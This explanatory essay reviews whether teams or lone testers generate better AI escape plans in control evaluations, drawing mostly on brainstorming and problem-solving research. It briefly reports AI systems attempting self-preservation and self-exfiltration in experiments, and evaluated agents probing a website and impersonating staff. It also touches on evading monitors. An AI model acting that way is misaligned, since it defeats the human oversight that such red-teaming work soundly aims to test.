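# Do groups of human attackers devise different AI escape plans than individuals?

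## What exactly is being compared, and why does it matter?

Red teaming is the practice of having people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from the military. By the 1960s, American planners were using a "red team" to stand in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and quotes a 2023 US presidential order, which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Everyday use is narrower. Georgetown University's technology policy centre, CSET (2024), reported that people at the 2024 DEF CON, a large hacker convention, mostly used the term to mean prompt-based testing, which involves typing things into a language model to make it misbehave.

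Developers can also test a model against a fixed list of known attacks, which is cheaper. But real adversaries study the target, drop what fails and tailor what works. A fixed list doesn't include the new attacks they devise. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this as the reason for using human attackers.

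Most red teamers play an outsider, such as a user who wants forbidden instructions, but here a human tester plays a misbehaving AI system and invents its escape plan. An escape plan is a way the system might get around its developers' restrictions, for instance by copying itself to computers they do not control. Escape is a form of what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them, so there is no plan for a red team to invent.

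The worry has some basis in observed behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI systems have attempted self-preservation and self-exfiltration (copying themselves out) in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. They reached no private data, and the incident fell well short of an escape, but it shows agents under test using an attacker's methods against a third party. Testers may also be underprepared for an AI system that plans its own escape. Such a system is an insider, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most AI experts do not consider insider risks.

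A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI system itself tried to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents* describes it as a game in which a red team tries to get a model to cause harm despite the safeguards, while a blue team runs the monitoring and other protections. The evaluation starts from the pessimistic assumption that the model may be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers do not want.

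If no one on the red team thinks of a plan that a capable AI system would produce, the safeguards pass a test they should have failed. So it matters whether testers working in groups think of different plans than testers working alone.

### Groups, pools and crowds

An interacting group is a set of people who exchange ideas, in person or online, while they work on the same task. A nominal group has the same number of people, but they work alone, and somebody later pools their results and removes the duplicates. A crowd is a large, open set of participants who work alone or in small teams, usually for prizes. As a current example, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A crowd does not have to involve prizes. *Ask What Your Country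 Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American exercise open to any adult resident, in which 457 people enrolled. A crowd does not fit clearly on either side of the comparison, because it resembles a nominal group when entrants keep their methods to themselves and an interacting group when they swap tips.

A team of four should be compared with four people working alone, known as a nominal group. Someone with four testers can realistically have them work together or separately, not use only one of them. Comparing the team with one person also mixes the effect of talking with the effect of having more people. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) explain in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* that the nominal group's score is the output to expect if interaction neither helped nor hurt, so any difference between the two groups is due to interaction. Both groups also need the same amount of time.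 In their first experiment, everyone had fifteen minutes, whether they worked alone or in a group of four.

### The bar a team has to clear

How much do four heads buy without any talking? Suppose each person working alone finds a particular attack with probability p, and one person's luck has no bearing on another's. One person misses it with probability 1 - p, and all n of them miss it with probability (1 - p)^n. The pool therefore finds it with probability

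1 - (1 - p)^n

The formula comes from Lorge and Solomon's *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955). Hoppe tested their model in a thesis, *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, and writes that a group can beat an individual simply because it has more people.

If p = 0.2 and n = 4, each person misses the attack 80% of the time, all four miss it 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time, and the pool finds it the other 59%. A real team therefore has to beat 59%. A team that finds the attack 50% of the time has two and a half times the success rate of a lone tester but still does worse than four testers working separately.

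Social scientists used to cite a 1932 experiment by M. E. Shaw as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. On one river-crossing puzzle, three of 21 individuals succeeded (14%), against three of five groups of four (60%). Lorge and Solomon showed that 46% of groups would be expected to succeed if their members worked separately and any one member's solution counted. Chance would produce a gap bigger than the remaining 14 points more than a third of the time. On a second puzzle, no individual succeeded but three groups did, which pooling individual solutions cannot explain. With only five groups, neither result deserves much weight, but the first shows how much a raw comparison can overstate the advantage of groups.

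The effect grows with the size of the pool and the rarity of the attack, so a large group can seem creative just because it has more people. If only one tester in a hundred would find a given attack, the chance that at least one person finds it is 4% with four independent testers and 98% with 400.

All of this assumes that testers find attacks independently, which real testers often don't. Suppose an attack occurs only to people with a certain technical background, which a fifth of testers have. Four testers drawn at random find it 59% of the time, as before. But if all four come from one office where either everybody has the background or nobody does, the chance falls to 20%, the same as for one tester. It is therefore safer to build nominal groups from real people, drawn from the same pool as the teams, than to trust the formula. A team could also do worse than the lone tester's 20%. Lorge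 and Solomon mention that a majority who can't solve a problem might stop a minority who can, though they did not expect this in Shaw's groups.

### Four meanings of "different"

Say the four testers in the meeting room really do come up with something different from the four in separate offices. Different how?

Groups might devise more distinct plans than individuals. This is the easiest of the four things to measure, which is probably why brainstorming researchers have mostly measured it. They have mostly found that people do better when they work apart.

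Groups might devise more varied plans than individuals. An attack family is a set of attacks that rest on the same idea and differ only in wording or detail, so fifty rewordings of one trick are fifty plans but only one family. The ideal measure of variety is coverage, the share of all workable attack families that a red team has found, but nobody knows how many workable families there are.

Groups might come up with a better best plan than individuals, whatever the rest of their plans are like. Quality measures can obscure this. Diehl and Stroebe point out that total quality, the sum of the ratings, largely tracks the number of ideas, and that studies using average quality or the number of good ideas found no consistent pattern.

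Or the plans might be longer and more intricate, with steps that depend on one another. A group could then do what none of its members can do alone, by combining their partial solutions. In Lorge and Solomon's example of a two-stage puzzle, 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. Four people who pool finished solutions succeed 48% of the time. If they can also combine one person's first half with another's second half, they succeed 61% of the time. The additional 13 points all come from groups in which nobody could have solved the whole puzzle. The percentages are guesses that Lorge and Solomon chose to fit Shaw's results, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it. A nominal group misses this gain unless whoever merges the lists also combines half-plans, and the usual procedure only removes duplicates.

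A defender should care about some of these four more than others, because an escape needs only one plan that works. Psychologists call a task "disjunctive" if only the best contribution counts and "additive" if contributions sum, and escaping is strongly disjunctive. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so a low average success rate should not have reassured any of the developers.

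Average success rates can even rank two red teams in the wrong order. Suppose each team has ten plans. Each of the first team's plans works 30% of the time, while the second team has one plan that works 90% of the time and nine that never work. The averages are 30% and 9%, so the first team looks more than three times as dangerous. But a system that gets only one try, and can tell a good plan from a bad one, would succeed 90% of the time with the second team's list and 30% of the time with the first team's.

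An exercise can also miss plans entirely. Developers can build a defence against a plan on the list, but the exercise won't alert them to one that no tester wrote down. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers, short of time, typically stuck to risk areas where success came easily, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. Such an exercise can produce a long list and a high success rate while missing the plans the defender most needs to know about.

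Teams that must agree on one plan also have to recognise their best idea, which is a separate skill from coming up with it. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) found in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* that people choosing among ideas preferred feasible ones to original ones. A team could therefore think of an unusual plan and then leave it out of its report.

### How thin the evidence is

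No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned testers to work together or alone against an AI system. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, also describes workplace collaboration between experts, testers and users as a gap in the research. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red teaming, of which 38 used human attackers. They list 14 of the 38 as individual work, five as team work and none as both. Comparing the five team exercises with the 14 individual ones would reveal little about the effect of teamwork, because red-teaming exercises vary widely in target, duration, pay and instructions. In 22,500 simulated attacks by an AI attacker, Feffer, Qian and colleagues found that features of the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples, predicted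 how often attacks succeeded.

The number of testers needed may be part of the explanation. Even if talking had a large effect, such as raising a team's chance of finding one particular attack from 59% to 75%, detecting it would take roughly 130 teams of four and as many nominal groups (at 80% power and 5% significance). That is more than 1,000 testers. An experiment that scored many attacks at once could use fewer, but it would still be a big undertaking.

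The remaining evidence comes by analogy from laboratory experiments on brainstorming and puzzles. These experiments have random assignment, but their weakness is the task. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 schoolboys suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, and none of their suggestions had to work against an opponent.

Software inspection, in which people look for faults in a design or specification, is a closer analogy. Across 31 teams, *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* found that the members' pooled individual results beat the list the team produced after meeting, for every class of defect. The fewer inspectors had spotted a defect beforehand, the more likely the team was to leave it off its list, which ought to worry anyone who runs a red team. In an experiment with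 54 students, *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) also found interacting teams less effective than nominal ones (pooled individuals), although the interacting teams reported fewer false positives. The analogy is limited because inspectors look for defects that are already on the page, whereas attackers have to invent a plan and often chain several steps.

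Public jailbreak competitions involve real attacks on real models, but entrants choose whether to take part and whether to share what they know, so the effects of skill, effort and collaboration are hard to separate. Capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into practice systems to retrieve hidden strings of text, have a similar problem because strong players can choose to team up. The problem remains even when researchers pick the teams. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study of teams analysing security threats, names team dynamics and differing background knowledge as its main confounders, and one of its teams had an extra member.

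Wargames come closest in one respect, since their cells (small teams that plan separately) devise whole strategies against a thinking opponent. But organisers can seldom run the same game many times, and they often rely on an umpire's opinion of whether a plan would have worked.

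## Do people think of more, and more varied, ideas together or apart?

The belief that groups are more inventive owes a lot to Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who coined the word "brainstorming". His four rules for a brainstorming meeting were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve other people's ideas, and criticise nothing. In 1957 he claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group that followed these rules as when working alone. Most people still expect groups to do better, and Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, report that this belief is common in North America, Western Europe and Japan.

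In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. They gave people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four, and then pooled the solo lists to form "nominal groups". The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

Diehl and Stroebe later listed 22 experiments that made the same comparison. Nominal groups produced more ideas than real groups in 18 of them and tied in the other four. Those ties were all among the five experiments with pairs, and all 17 experiments with larger groups found a loss from working together. In an experiment with groups of five, seven and nine, the gap widened as the groups grew. Testers may therefore lose few ideas by working in pairs but many by meeting in a group of nine.

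### Why talking costs ideas

Researchers had three main explanations. Group members might free ride, leaving the work to others. They might keep ideas to themselves for fear of being judged. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe tried to separate these explanations in four experiments in 1987.

They first tested whether free riding explained the loss. When a group hands in one joint list, nobody can see who contributed what. So the experimenters told half of their 48 schoolboys that they would score each boy individually, and told the other half that they would score only the total for four boys. Individual scoring raised the groups' average from 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the nominal groups' average from 65 to 84, so it did not close the gap. Working together or apart accounted for 83%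 of the variation in the number of ideas, and the scoring rule for only 8%.

This experiment also included ratings of quality. The average originality and feasibility of the ideas hardly differed between real and nominal groups, but the nominal groups had more ideas of every kind, including more good ones (13 against three with individual scoring, and six against two with collective scoring). This matters for who has the best plan, because when two lists are equally good on average, the longer one will usually contain the best idea.

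The next experiment tested the effect of fear of judgement on 36 students, all working alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas. Others believed that psychology classes would watch a video of them. The rest only spoke into a microphone. Averaged over the four topics, students without an audience produced 47 ideas, and students with either kind of audience produced 26. Diehl and Stroebe had expected the effect only on controversial topics, but it was just as strong on harmless ones, such as how to improve television. Fear of judgement can evidently make people produce far fewer ideas. But the experiment didn't include groups, so it couldn't show that this fear is what holds them back.

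They tested the fear explanation in a third experiment with 64 students, some in groups of four and some alone. If group members already worry about each other's opinions, outside judges should make little difference to them and a large difference to people working alone. With individual scoring, the threat of outside judgement cut the nominal groups' output from 102 ideas to 66, and the real groups' from 53 to 40. With collective scoring, it made little difference to either. The larger drop among people working alone fits the fear explanation, but it was far from statistically significant. With only two groups in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The overall gap between nominal and real groups is harder to dismiss, because even the worst condition for nominal groups (66 ideas) produced more than the best one for real groups (53).

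The fourth experiment is the most informative, because it made people wait their turn without putting them in a group. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, each with four lights, one for each member of their foursome. A sensor switched on a person's light when they began to talk and switched it off 1.5 seconds after they stopped. In two conditions, people could speak only when nobody else's light was on. In a third, they could ignore the lights.

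| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Real group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone in the usual way | 106 |

The people who took turns but heard nothing had no ideas from others to distract them, and no other members were listening to them. They still produced less than half as many ideas as the people who ignored the lights. Having to wait was enough by itself to cause a loss as large as the one in real groups. Lack of time wasn't the problem either, since the real groups talked for only 73% of the session.

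Each condition had only three groups of four, so the experiment could detect a halving but not a much smaller difference, and it can't show whether the gap between 38 and 56 is real. Everyone was scored individually, so free riding might still add to the loss in ordinary meetings. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis with 171 students in groups of three, supports the main result. Groups with less blocking had significantly more ideas, while outside evaluation had no significant effect.

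Some researchers doubted that blocking was the main cause. In an article on why brainstorming remains popular, Byron quotes a meta-analysis that called this popularity "unequivocally and substantively misguided". The meta-analysis confirmed that real groups do worse in both the quantity and quality of ideas. It also found bigger losses in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. It argued that this pattern pointed more to social causes, such as self-consciousness, than to procedural ones, such as taking turns. Stroebe and Diehl criticized the meta-analysis in print, and another researcher then published a competing one.

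The experimenter's presence suggests that self-consciousness matters. Group size is weaker evidence of this, because people in larger groups also wait longer to speak. The experiments in a meta-analysis differ from one another in many ways at once, whereas the experiment with the lights changed little besides the waiting. The most likely explanation is that blocking causes most of the loss in ordinary spoken brainstorming and that fear of judgement can add to it.

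*When Feedback Backfires*, a recent experiment with virtual teams, tested a display that showed how long each member had spoken. The researchers hoped it would balance participation and help creativity, but teams with the display averaged seven ideas, while teams without it averaged 12. This suggests that managers can reduce the number of ideas a team produces by monitoring it too closely. The experiment compared teams only with other teams, so it can't show whether either kind would have produced more ideas than people working alone.

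### How waiting breaks a train of thought

It is a little surprising that waiting to speak hurts idea generation so much, since group members could presumably think while others talk. *How the group affects the mind* (2006) offers a model called SIAM ("search for ideas in associative memory") to explain this.

In this model, people get ideas by searching their memory repeatedly, and each search has two stages. In the first, knowledge activation, the question brings some related knowledge to mind. Someone asked to suggest improvements to a suburb might think of traffic. In the second, idea production, the person uses that knowledge to form ideas, such as a lower speed limit, a new bus route and a cycle path. Ideas that draw on the same knowledge come quickly, one after another, and make up a train of thought. When the person tries and fails to think of more traffic ideas, they search their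 memory again and may land on schools or shops.

Taking turns interferes with both stages. Suppose the person thinks of the bus route while somebody else is speaking. They have to remember the idea until they can say it. Diehl and Stroebe point out that short-term memory holds only a few ideas at a time, so the wait may stop people from developing new ones. By the time the person has mentioned the bus route, their knowledge about traffic may have left short-term memory, and they never think of the cycle path. They have to start a new search, which another speaker may also interrupt. This would explain how a group can lose half its ideas even when its meeting has plenty of silence.

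Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, tested the account by having individuals enter ideas at computer terminals that made them wait. Across three experiments, long delays disrupted how people organised their ideas, and unpredictable delays made them move less readily between different kinds of idea. People in a real meeting don't know exactly when they will get to speak, so a talking group may lose variety as well as quantity, even if its members never copy one another.

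Under the same model, groups may have an advantage because other people's ideas can help activate a person's knowledge about the problem. If a colleague mentions schools, a person who was stuck on traffic can start a new train of thought. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* describes computer simulations of a similar memory model, in which groups could produce ideas that people would be less likely to reach alone.

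But a colleague might just as easily mention another bus route, which would send the listener back to thinking about traffic. So whether listening helps depends on what the others say. People in a group with similar backgrounds will mostly hear ideas they would have thought of anyway. A red team of only security engineers might get little from sharing ideas, while an engineer and a former fraud investigator might each raise topics the other would have missed.

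### Do groups stay in the same few categories?

*Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size* (2023) recounts Taylor, Berry and Block's earlier conclusion that working in a group may steer everyone's thinking in similar directions, making their ideas less varied. Researchers now often call this convergence.

The evidence was that people working alone had more ideas that nobody else had. This isn't proof, because anyone who produces twice as many ideas will tend to produce more rare ones too. A better test would check whether groups cover fewer categories even when they have just as many ideas.

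*Collaborative fixation* (Kohn and Smith, 2010) describes three experiments on whether other people's ideas cause fixation, in which a person gets stuck on what they have already seen. In one experiment, each participant exchanged ideas over a chat window with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner sent between one and 20 typical ideas from the most common categories. According to an account quoted in *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm*, on Mequoda's marketing blog, participants who saw many of these ideas came up with less novel ideas in fewer categories, but the total number of ideas did not change significantly. They explored the suggested categories more deeply and neglected the rest. A red-team manager who only counted attacks would not notice such a loss of coverage.

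The experiment used a planted partner who sent only obvious ideas, so it shows that fixation can happen, but not how often it happens in real groups. The thesis *An examination of fixation in brainstorming* gives more direct evidence. It found that exchanging ideas in a group led members to explore fewer domains, and that people conformed to others' suggestions. But it reports three experiments that closely resemble Kohn and Smith's, so the thesis and the article probably don't independently confirm each other.

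Fixation also seems to be reversible. Mequoda reports that a five-minute unrelated task was enough to end it in people who had seen the fixating ideas. A break halfway through made no difference to people who hadn't seen them, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. So a team that has spent an hour on the same kind of attack might recover some variety by stopping for a while.

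Stroebe and colleagues found that people who explored a category deeply had more original ideas. The obvious ideas come first, and someone who keeps going has to find less obvious ones. A converging group could therefore miss whole categories of attack and still come up with an unusually good plan in the category it did explore. Kohn and Smith recommend interaction when the aim is to explore a few categories in depth. For a red team, interaction would make sense once somebody has found a promising weakness, but it would be a poor way to find out which weaknesses exist.

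Groups may also be good at combining existing ideas. In an experiment by Kohn, Paulus and Choi that The Psychologist describes, participants received either rare or common ideas and had to combine them. Judges rated the groups' combinations of rare ideas as more novel and more feasible than those of people working alone, and the groups' combinations of common ideas had more impact. This is the opposite of the usual brainstorming result, and the task may be closer to how people build an escape plan with several steps. However, the participants didn't have to come up with the ideas themselves, which is the stage at which groups usually do worse.

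Working apart doesn't guarantee variety either. In the 2025 study *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, people listed uses for a shield or an umbrella, some with the help of Google and some without. The researchers drew thousands of random nominal groups of between one and 20 people and counted the distinct ideas in each. For the shield, groups without Google had more ideas at every size. For the umbrella, groups with Google had more up to a size of eight, but groups without it had more from nine upwards. Google helped individuals with the umbrella, but it also gave many of them the same ideas, and the duplicates mattered more as the group grew.

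Putting red-team testers in separate offices won't make them independent if they all start by reading the same list of published attacks, because this will lead them to similar ideas.

### Does typing solve the problem?

If waiting to speak causes most of the loss, people should do better when they don't have to wait. In electronic brainstorming, people type their ideas whenever they like and read each other's on screen. Brainwriting works the same way with notes on paper. Most red teamers work at a keyboard, so this research probably applies to them better than experiments in which people talk around a table.

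Groups that type their ideas almost always outperform groups that speak them, according to the literature review in *Improving Human Effectiveness for Extreme-Scale Problem Solving* (Dornburg, Stevens and colleagues, 2007). The review describes an experiment by Valacich and colleagues in which some groups used ordinary brainstorming software and others used a version that let only one person type at a time. The groups with the ordinary software did better, so the advantage of typing seems to come from not having to wait for a turn.

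Typing also lets people contribute anonymously. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Dornburg and colleagues also describe, groups that typed anonymously were more productive than groups that put their names to their ideas, talked aloud or worked separately. They also had more ideas that were highly controversial. Anonymity could matter in a company whose testers hesitate to suggest an embarrassing way to defeat a colleague's safeguard.

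It is much less clear whether typing together beats working alone. Dornburg and colleagues found that typing groups did better in some studies, nominal groups did better in others, and some studies showed no difference. Most of the studies used groups of three or four. Typing groups did better in the studies with groups of 12 to 18.

Duplication is one plausible reason why group size would matter. Suppose there are 100 equally obvious ideas, and everyone working alone lists 20 of them at random. Four people will write 80 entries, including about 59 different ideas. Sixteen people will write 320 entries but only about 97 different ideas, so 70% of their entries are repeats. If they could see one another's lists, they could stop repeating the obvious ideas and spend the time looking for others. This would help a group of 16 much more than a group of four. But seeing all those obvious ideas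 on the screen could also cause fixation.

The evidence for large groups also comes from a small circle of researchers. Dornburg and colleagues cite four papers for it, and three of them share two authors, Dennis and Valacich. *Electronic Brainstorming*, an openly sceptical paper from 1999, compared people working alone (nominal groups) with groups typing anonymously, typing under their names and talking. Some groups already knew each other and others had just met, and some topics were more sensitive than others. Overall, nominal groups did significantly better than the other three kinds. Even in conditions meant to favour typing, they were at least as productive as the typing groups. The paper suggests that typing has drawbacks of its own and that seeing other people's ideas helps less than supporters of typing expected.

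Rietzschel and Nijstad are more positive. They conclude that the loss disappears when people don't have to take turns, and that typed or written exchange can lead to ideas that people probably wouldn't have had alone. Both sides agree that typing removes much of the loss caused by talking, but they disagree about how much groups can gain beyond that. For a red team of four, using a shared document instead of four private ones probably makes a modest difference, for better or worse. The difference could be larger for a team of 15, but the evidence for teams that large depends on a handful of studies.

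### Do the results hold for professionals?

The participants in most of these experiments were students, and they often worked on silly questions. A common one was what would happen if everybody had an extra thumb on each hand. Professionals who care about the problem might behave differently.

Diehl and Stroebe list *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) among the experiments in which nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled afterward, had more ideas than real groups. The participants were 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, and each worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four. *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting* likewise found that employees discussing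 an issue from their own jobs in groups of four had about half as many ideas as nominal groups.

Dornburg and colleagues ran a more ambitious experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They wanted a "wickedly difficult" problem, meaning one where people disagree even about what the problem is. The laboratory's president supplied questions about how employees come to identify with their workplace, how to balance management with employees' autonomy, and how to develop leaders. Volunteers had four days to post ideas on a website. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either their whole group's posts or only their own. Thirty people contributed in the group condition and 39 in the solo condition.

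George Davidson, a member of the research team, said in Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia research team studies best way to solve wicked problems* that the team had expected the online group to do better. People working alone contributed about 25 ideas each and group members about 19, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two raters scored the ideas from one to seven, and the researchers compared each person's best score on each day. The people working alone did significantly better on all three measures, averaging 4.7 against 3.7 for originality, 3.8 against 3.3 for feasibility, and 4.3 against 3.6 for effectiveness.

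This test has serious weaknesses, though it looks ideal for our question because technical staff worked on a hard problem for several days without having to take turns. There was only one group, and its 30 members read each other's posts, so they were not 30 independent pieces of evidence. One dull early discussion could have affected all of them. The analysis also compared the average person's best idea in each condition rather than the single best idea each condition produced, which is what would matter to an attacker.

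The website was a problem too. Group members complained that they couldn't tell which posts were new or reply to them properly, and one wrote that people were "just posting in isolation". Nine more people in the group condition than in the solo condition logged on and left without contributing. The instructions wrongly told people in the solo condition that they would be able to see others' posts, which annoyed many of them. The number of volunteers is also uncertain. The report gives 120, while a conference version, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Brainstorming In an Industrial Setting*, gives 147.

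The group in the experiment may have converged on common themes. Dornburg and colleagues used software to map which terms appeared together in people's posts. The group's terms were more tightly linked, while the solo posts had a core of related terms with a single connection to the rest. However, the researchers warn that the group also wrote less text, which could produce the same pattern by itself.

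Sandia's result is therefore weak evidence against large online groups, though it is also a reason for caution about the favourable studies with groups of 12 to 18. Dornburg and colleagues suggest that 30 people may produce more posts than anyone can keep in mind while thinking of their own ideas.

### What idea counts leave out

People who brainstorm in groups tend to overrate how well it went. In the study of employees in groups of four, group work gave people a more favourable view of their own performance, and they believed they would do better in a group than alone. The Psychologist describes several possible reasons. Group discussion rarely stops, so members feel they are making progress even when they are contributing nothing. They may later mistake other people's ideas for their own. They can also see others struggling, which makes their own difficulty seem normal. A red team's own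 impression is therefore poor evidence that its session was productive.

Still, ideas per hour may be the wrong thing to measure. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite Sutton and Hargadon's 1996 point that organisations also hold brainstorming sessions for other reasons. Employees hear a variety of ideas, may learn from them, and find out who knows what. The sessions can also bring a team together and impress clients.

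None of this rebuts the experiments, since a meeting can be worth holding and still produce fewer ideas. But laboratory groups usually meet once, for about fifteen minutes, so their members have no later chance to use what they learned about one another. A permanent red team keeps working together. If a tester learns in March that a colleague understands payment systems, the benefit may come in June, when a half-finished plan requires that knowledge, and a count of ideas from the March meeting would miss it.

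## When does a group find what its members would miss alone?

Brainstorming experiments give credit for every idea, including ones that would never work. A red team's plan has to work, and many plans have several steps, any of which can ruin the plan. If a plan has five steps and each independently has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works 33% of the time. If a colleague catches enough mistakes to raise each step to 90%, the plan works 59% of the time. Catching mistakes is therefore valuable in a long plan, but counting ideas doesn't measure this benefit.

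The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called a task "intellective" if people can prove that an answer is right, as with an anagram, and "judgmental" if they can only argue about it, as with choosing a slogan. A member who finds the answer to an intellective task can usually convince the others, but a group working on a judgmental task may reject its best idea.

Devising an escape plan can be either kind of task. If testers can try the plan on a copy of the system, the result settles any disagreement about whether it works. If they can only describe it on paper, perhaps because it assumes abilities that current AI systems lack, they have to judge whether it would work.

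### Puzzles with a provable answer

Some of the best evidence for groups comes from a code-breaking puzzle called letters-to-numbers. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses what a letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. The solver tries to crack the whole code in as few trials as possible.

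Some sums reveal much more than others. When ten letters each stand for a different digit from 0 to 9, they always add up to 45. If the answer comes back as DG, then D must be 4 and G must be 5. Many people might never think of this trick, but once one group member mentions it, the others can check it in seconds.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues gave two of these problems to individuals and to groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. According to Scientific American, pairs did only as well as two people working separately.

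In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with 90 students. They stopped everyone after ten trials and counted a failure as 11 trials.

| Who worked on the puzzle | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 |
| Pair | 8.9 |
| Best of two people working separately | 8.9 |
| Group of three | 6.7 |
| Best of three people working separately | 8.5 |

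Groups of three also wasted fewer trials. The 30 people working alone proposed 34 sums that only restated an earlier one, while the ten groups of three proposed four. Wiley and Jensen took this as a sign that group members were checking each other's suggestions. Having a single member who was good at maths also seemed to help groups of three but not pairs, though only four of the groups of three had exactly one such member.

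The puzzle is scored by the number of attempts rather than the time taken. Three people who worked separately until one of them cracked the code would use about 25 trials between them, compared with 6.7 for a group of three. That is a big advantage for the group if every failed escape attempt might alert a monitor, but it matters much less if failed attempts have no consequences.

On each trial of Wiley and Jensen's experiment, every group member came up with their own guess before the group discussed the guesses and chose one. Thinking alone before the discussion may have reduced the production blocking that hurts brainstorming groups.

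People can also use what they learn in a group when they later work alone. Laughlin, Carey and Kerr (2008), in *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, had sets of three people solve four of these puzzles in a row, and some sets switched from group to solo work. Solving one puzzle together was enough to improve people's later solo work. On the second and third puzzles, people who had switched did as well alone as groups did. A joint session might therefore make each tester more capable, though it could also make their later plans more alike.

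Groups may be better at rejecting wrong answers than at finding right ones. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required working out a rule. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding correct ones.

### Do harder tasks favour groups?

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, made one task harder in steps while keeping everything else the same. People had to assign students to rooms to suit the students as well as possible, while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple version might have six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Everyone first did some of these tasks alone. The researchers then randomly assigned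 828 people to work either alone or in groups of three that could chat by text.

One study compared each group with individuals from a nominal group, which is three people who worked alone. The comparisons used the person who had the highest score in the first round, the fastest person, and the most efficient person (highest score per minute). On the simplest tasks, groups were considerably less efficient than these individuals, but on the most complex task they were more efficient than all of them.

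The researchers recorded the time of every move and found that groups spent longer than individuals looking for improvements after finding their best solution, and longer deciding to submit. These delays were about the same at every level of difficulty. But the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew as the task became harder, until it exceeded the delays.

This result is less favourable to groups than it sounds. Efficiency here depends on elapsed time, but a group of three uses three people's time. The groups' solutions also scored slightly lower than those of the person with the highest earlier score. Choosing the best of all three people's finished solutions would do at least as well as relying on that person, and often better, because the person with the highest earlier score won't always produce the best solution. An attacker who needs one excellent plan and has plenty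 of time might therefore do better with three separate attempts, even on a complex task.

Groups also failed 14% of the time to hand in the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest scorers. This explains only part of the gap in quality. Even the best solutions groups found along the way were no better than the highest scorers'.

Groups tried more solutions than individuals and moved further from their first complete one, which seems to contradict the evidence on convergence. But each group was compared with one person, so the finding can't show whether a group explores more widely than three people working alone whose attempts are pooled.

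*The Task Space* shows how risky it is to generalise from the room task alone. In its experiment, 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on some of 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of the conditions, but they beat its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than that best member to 60% better.

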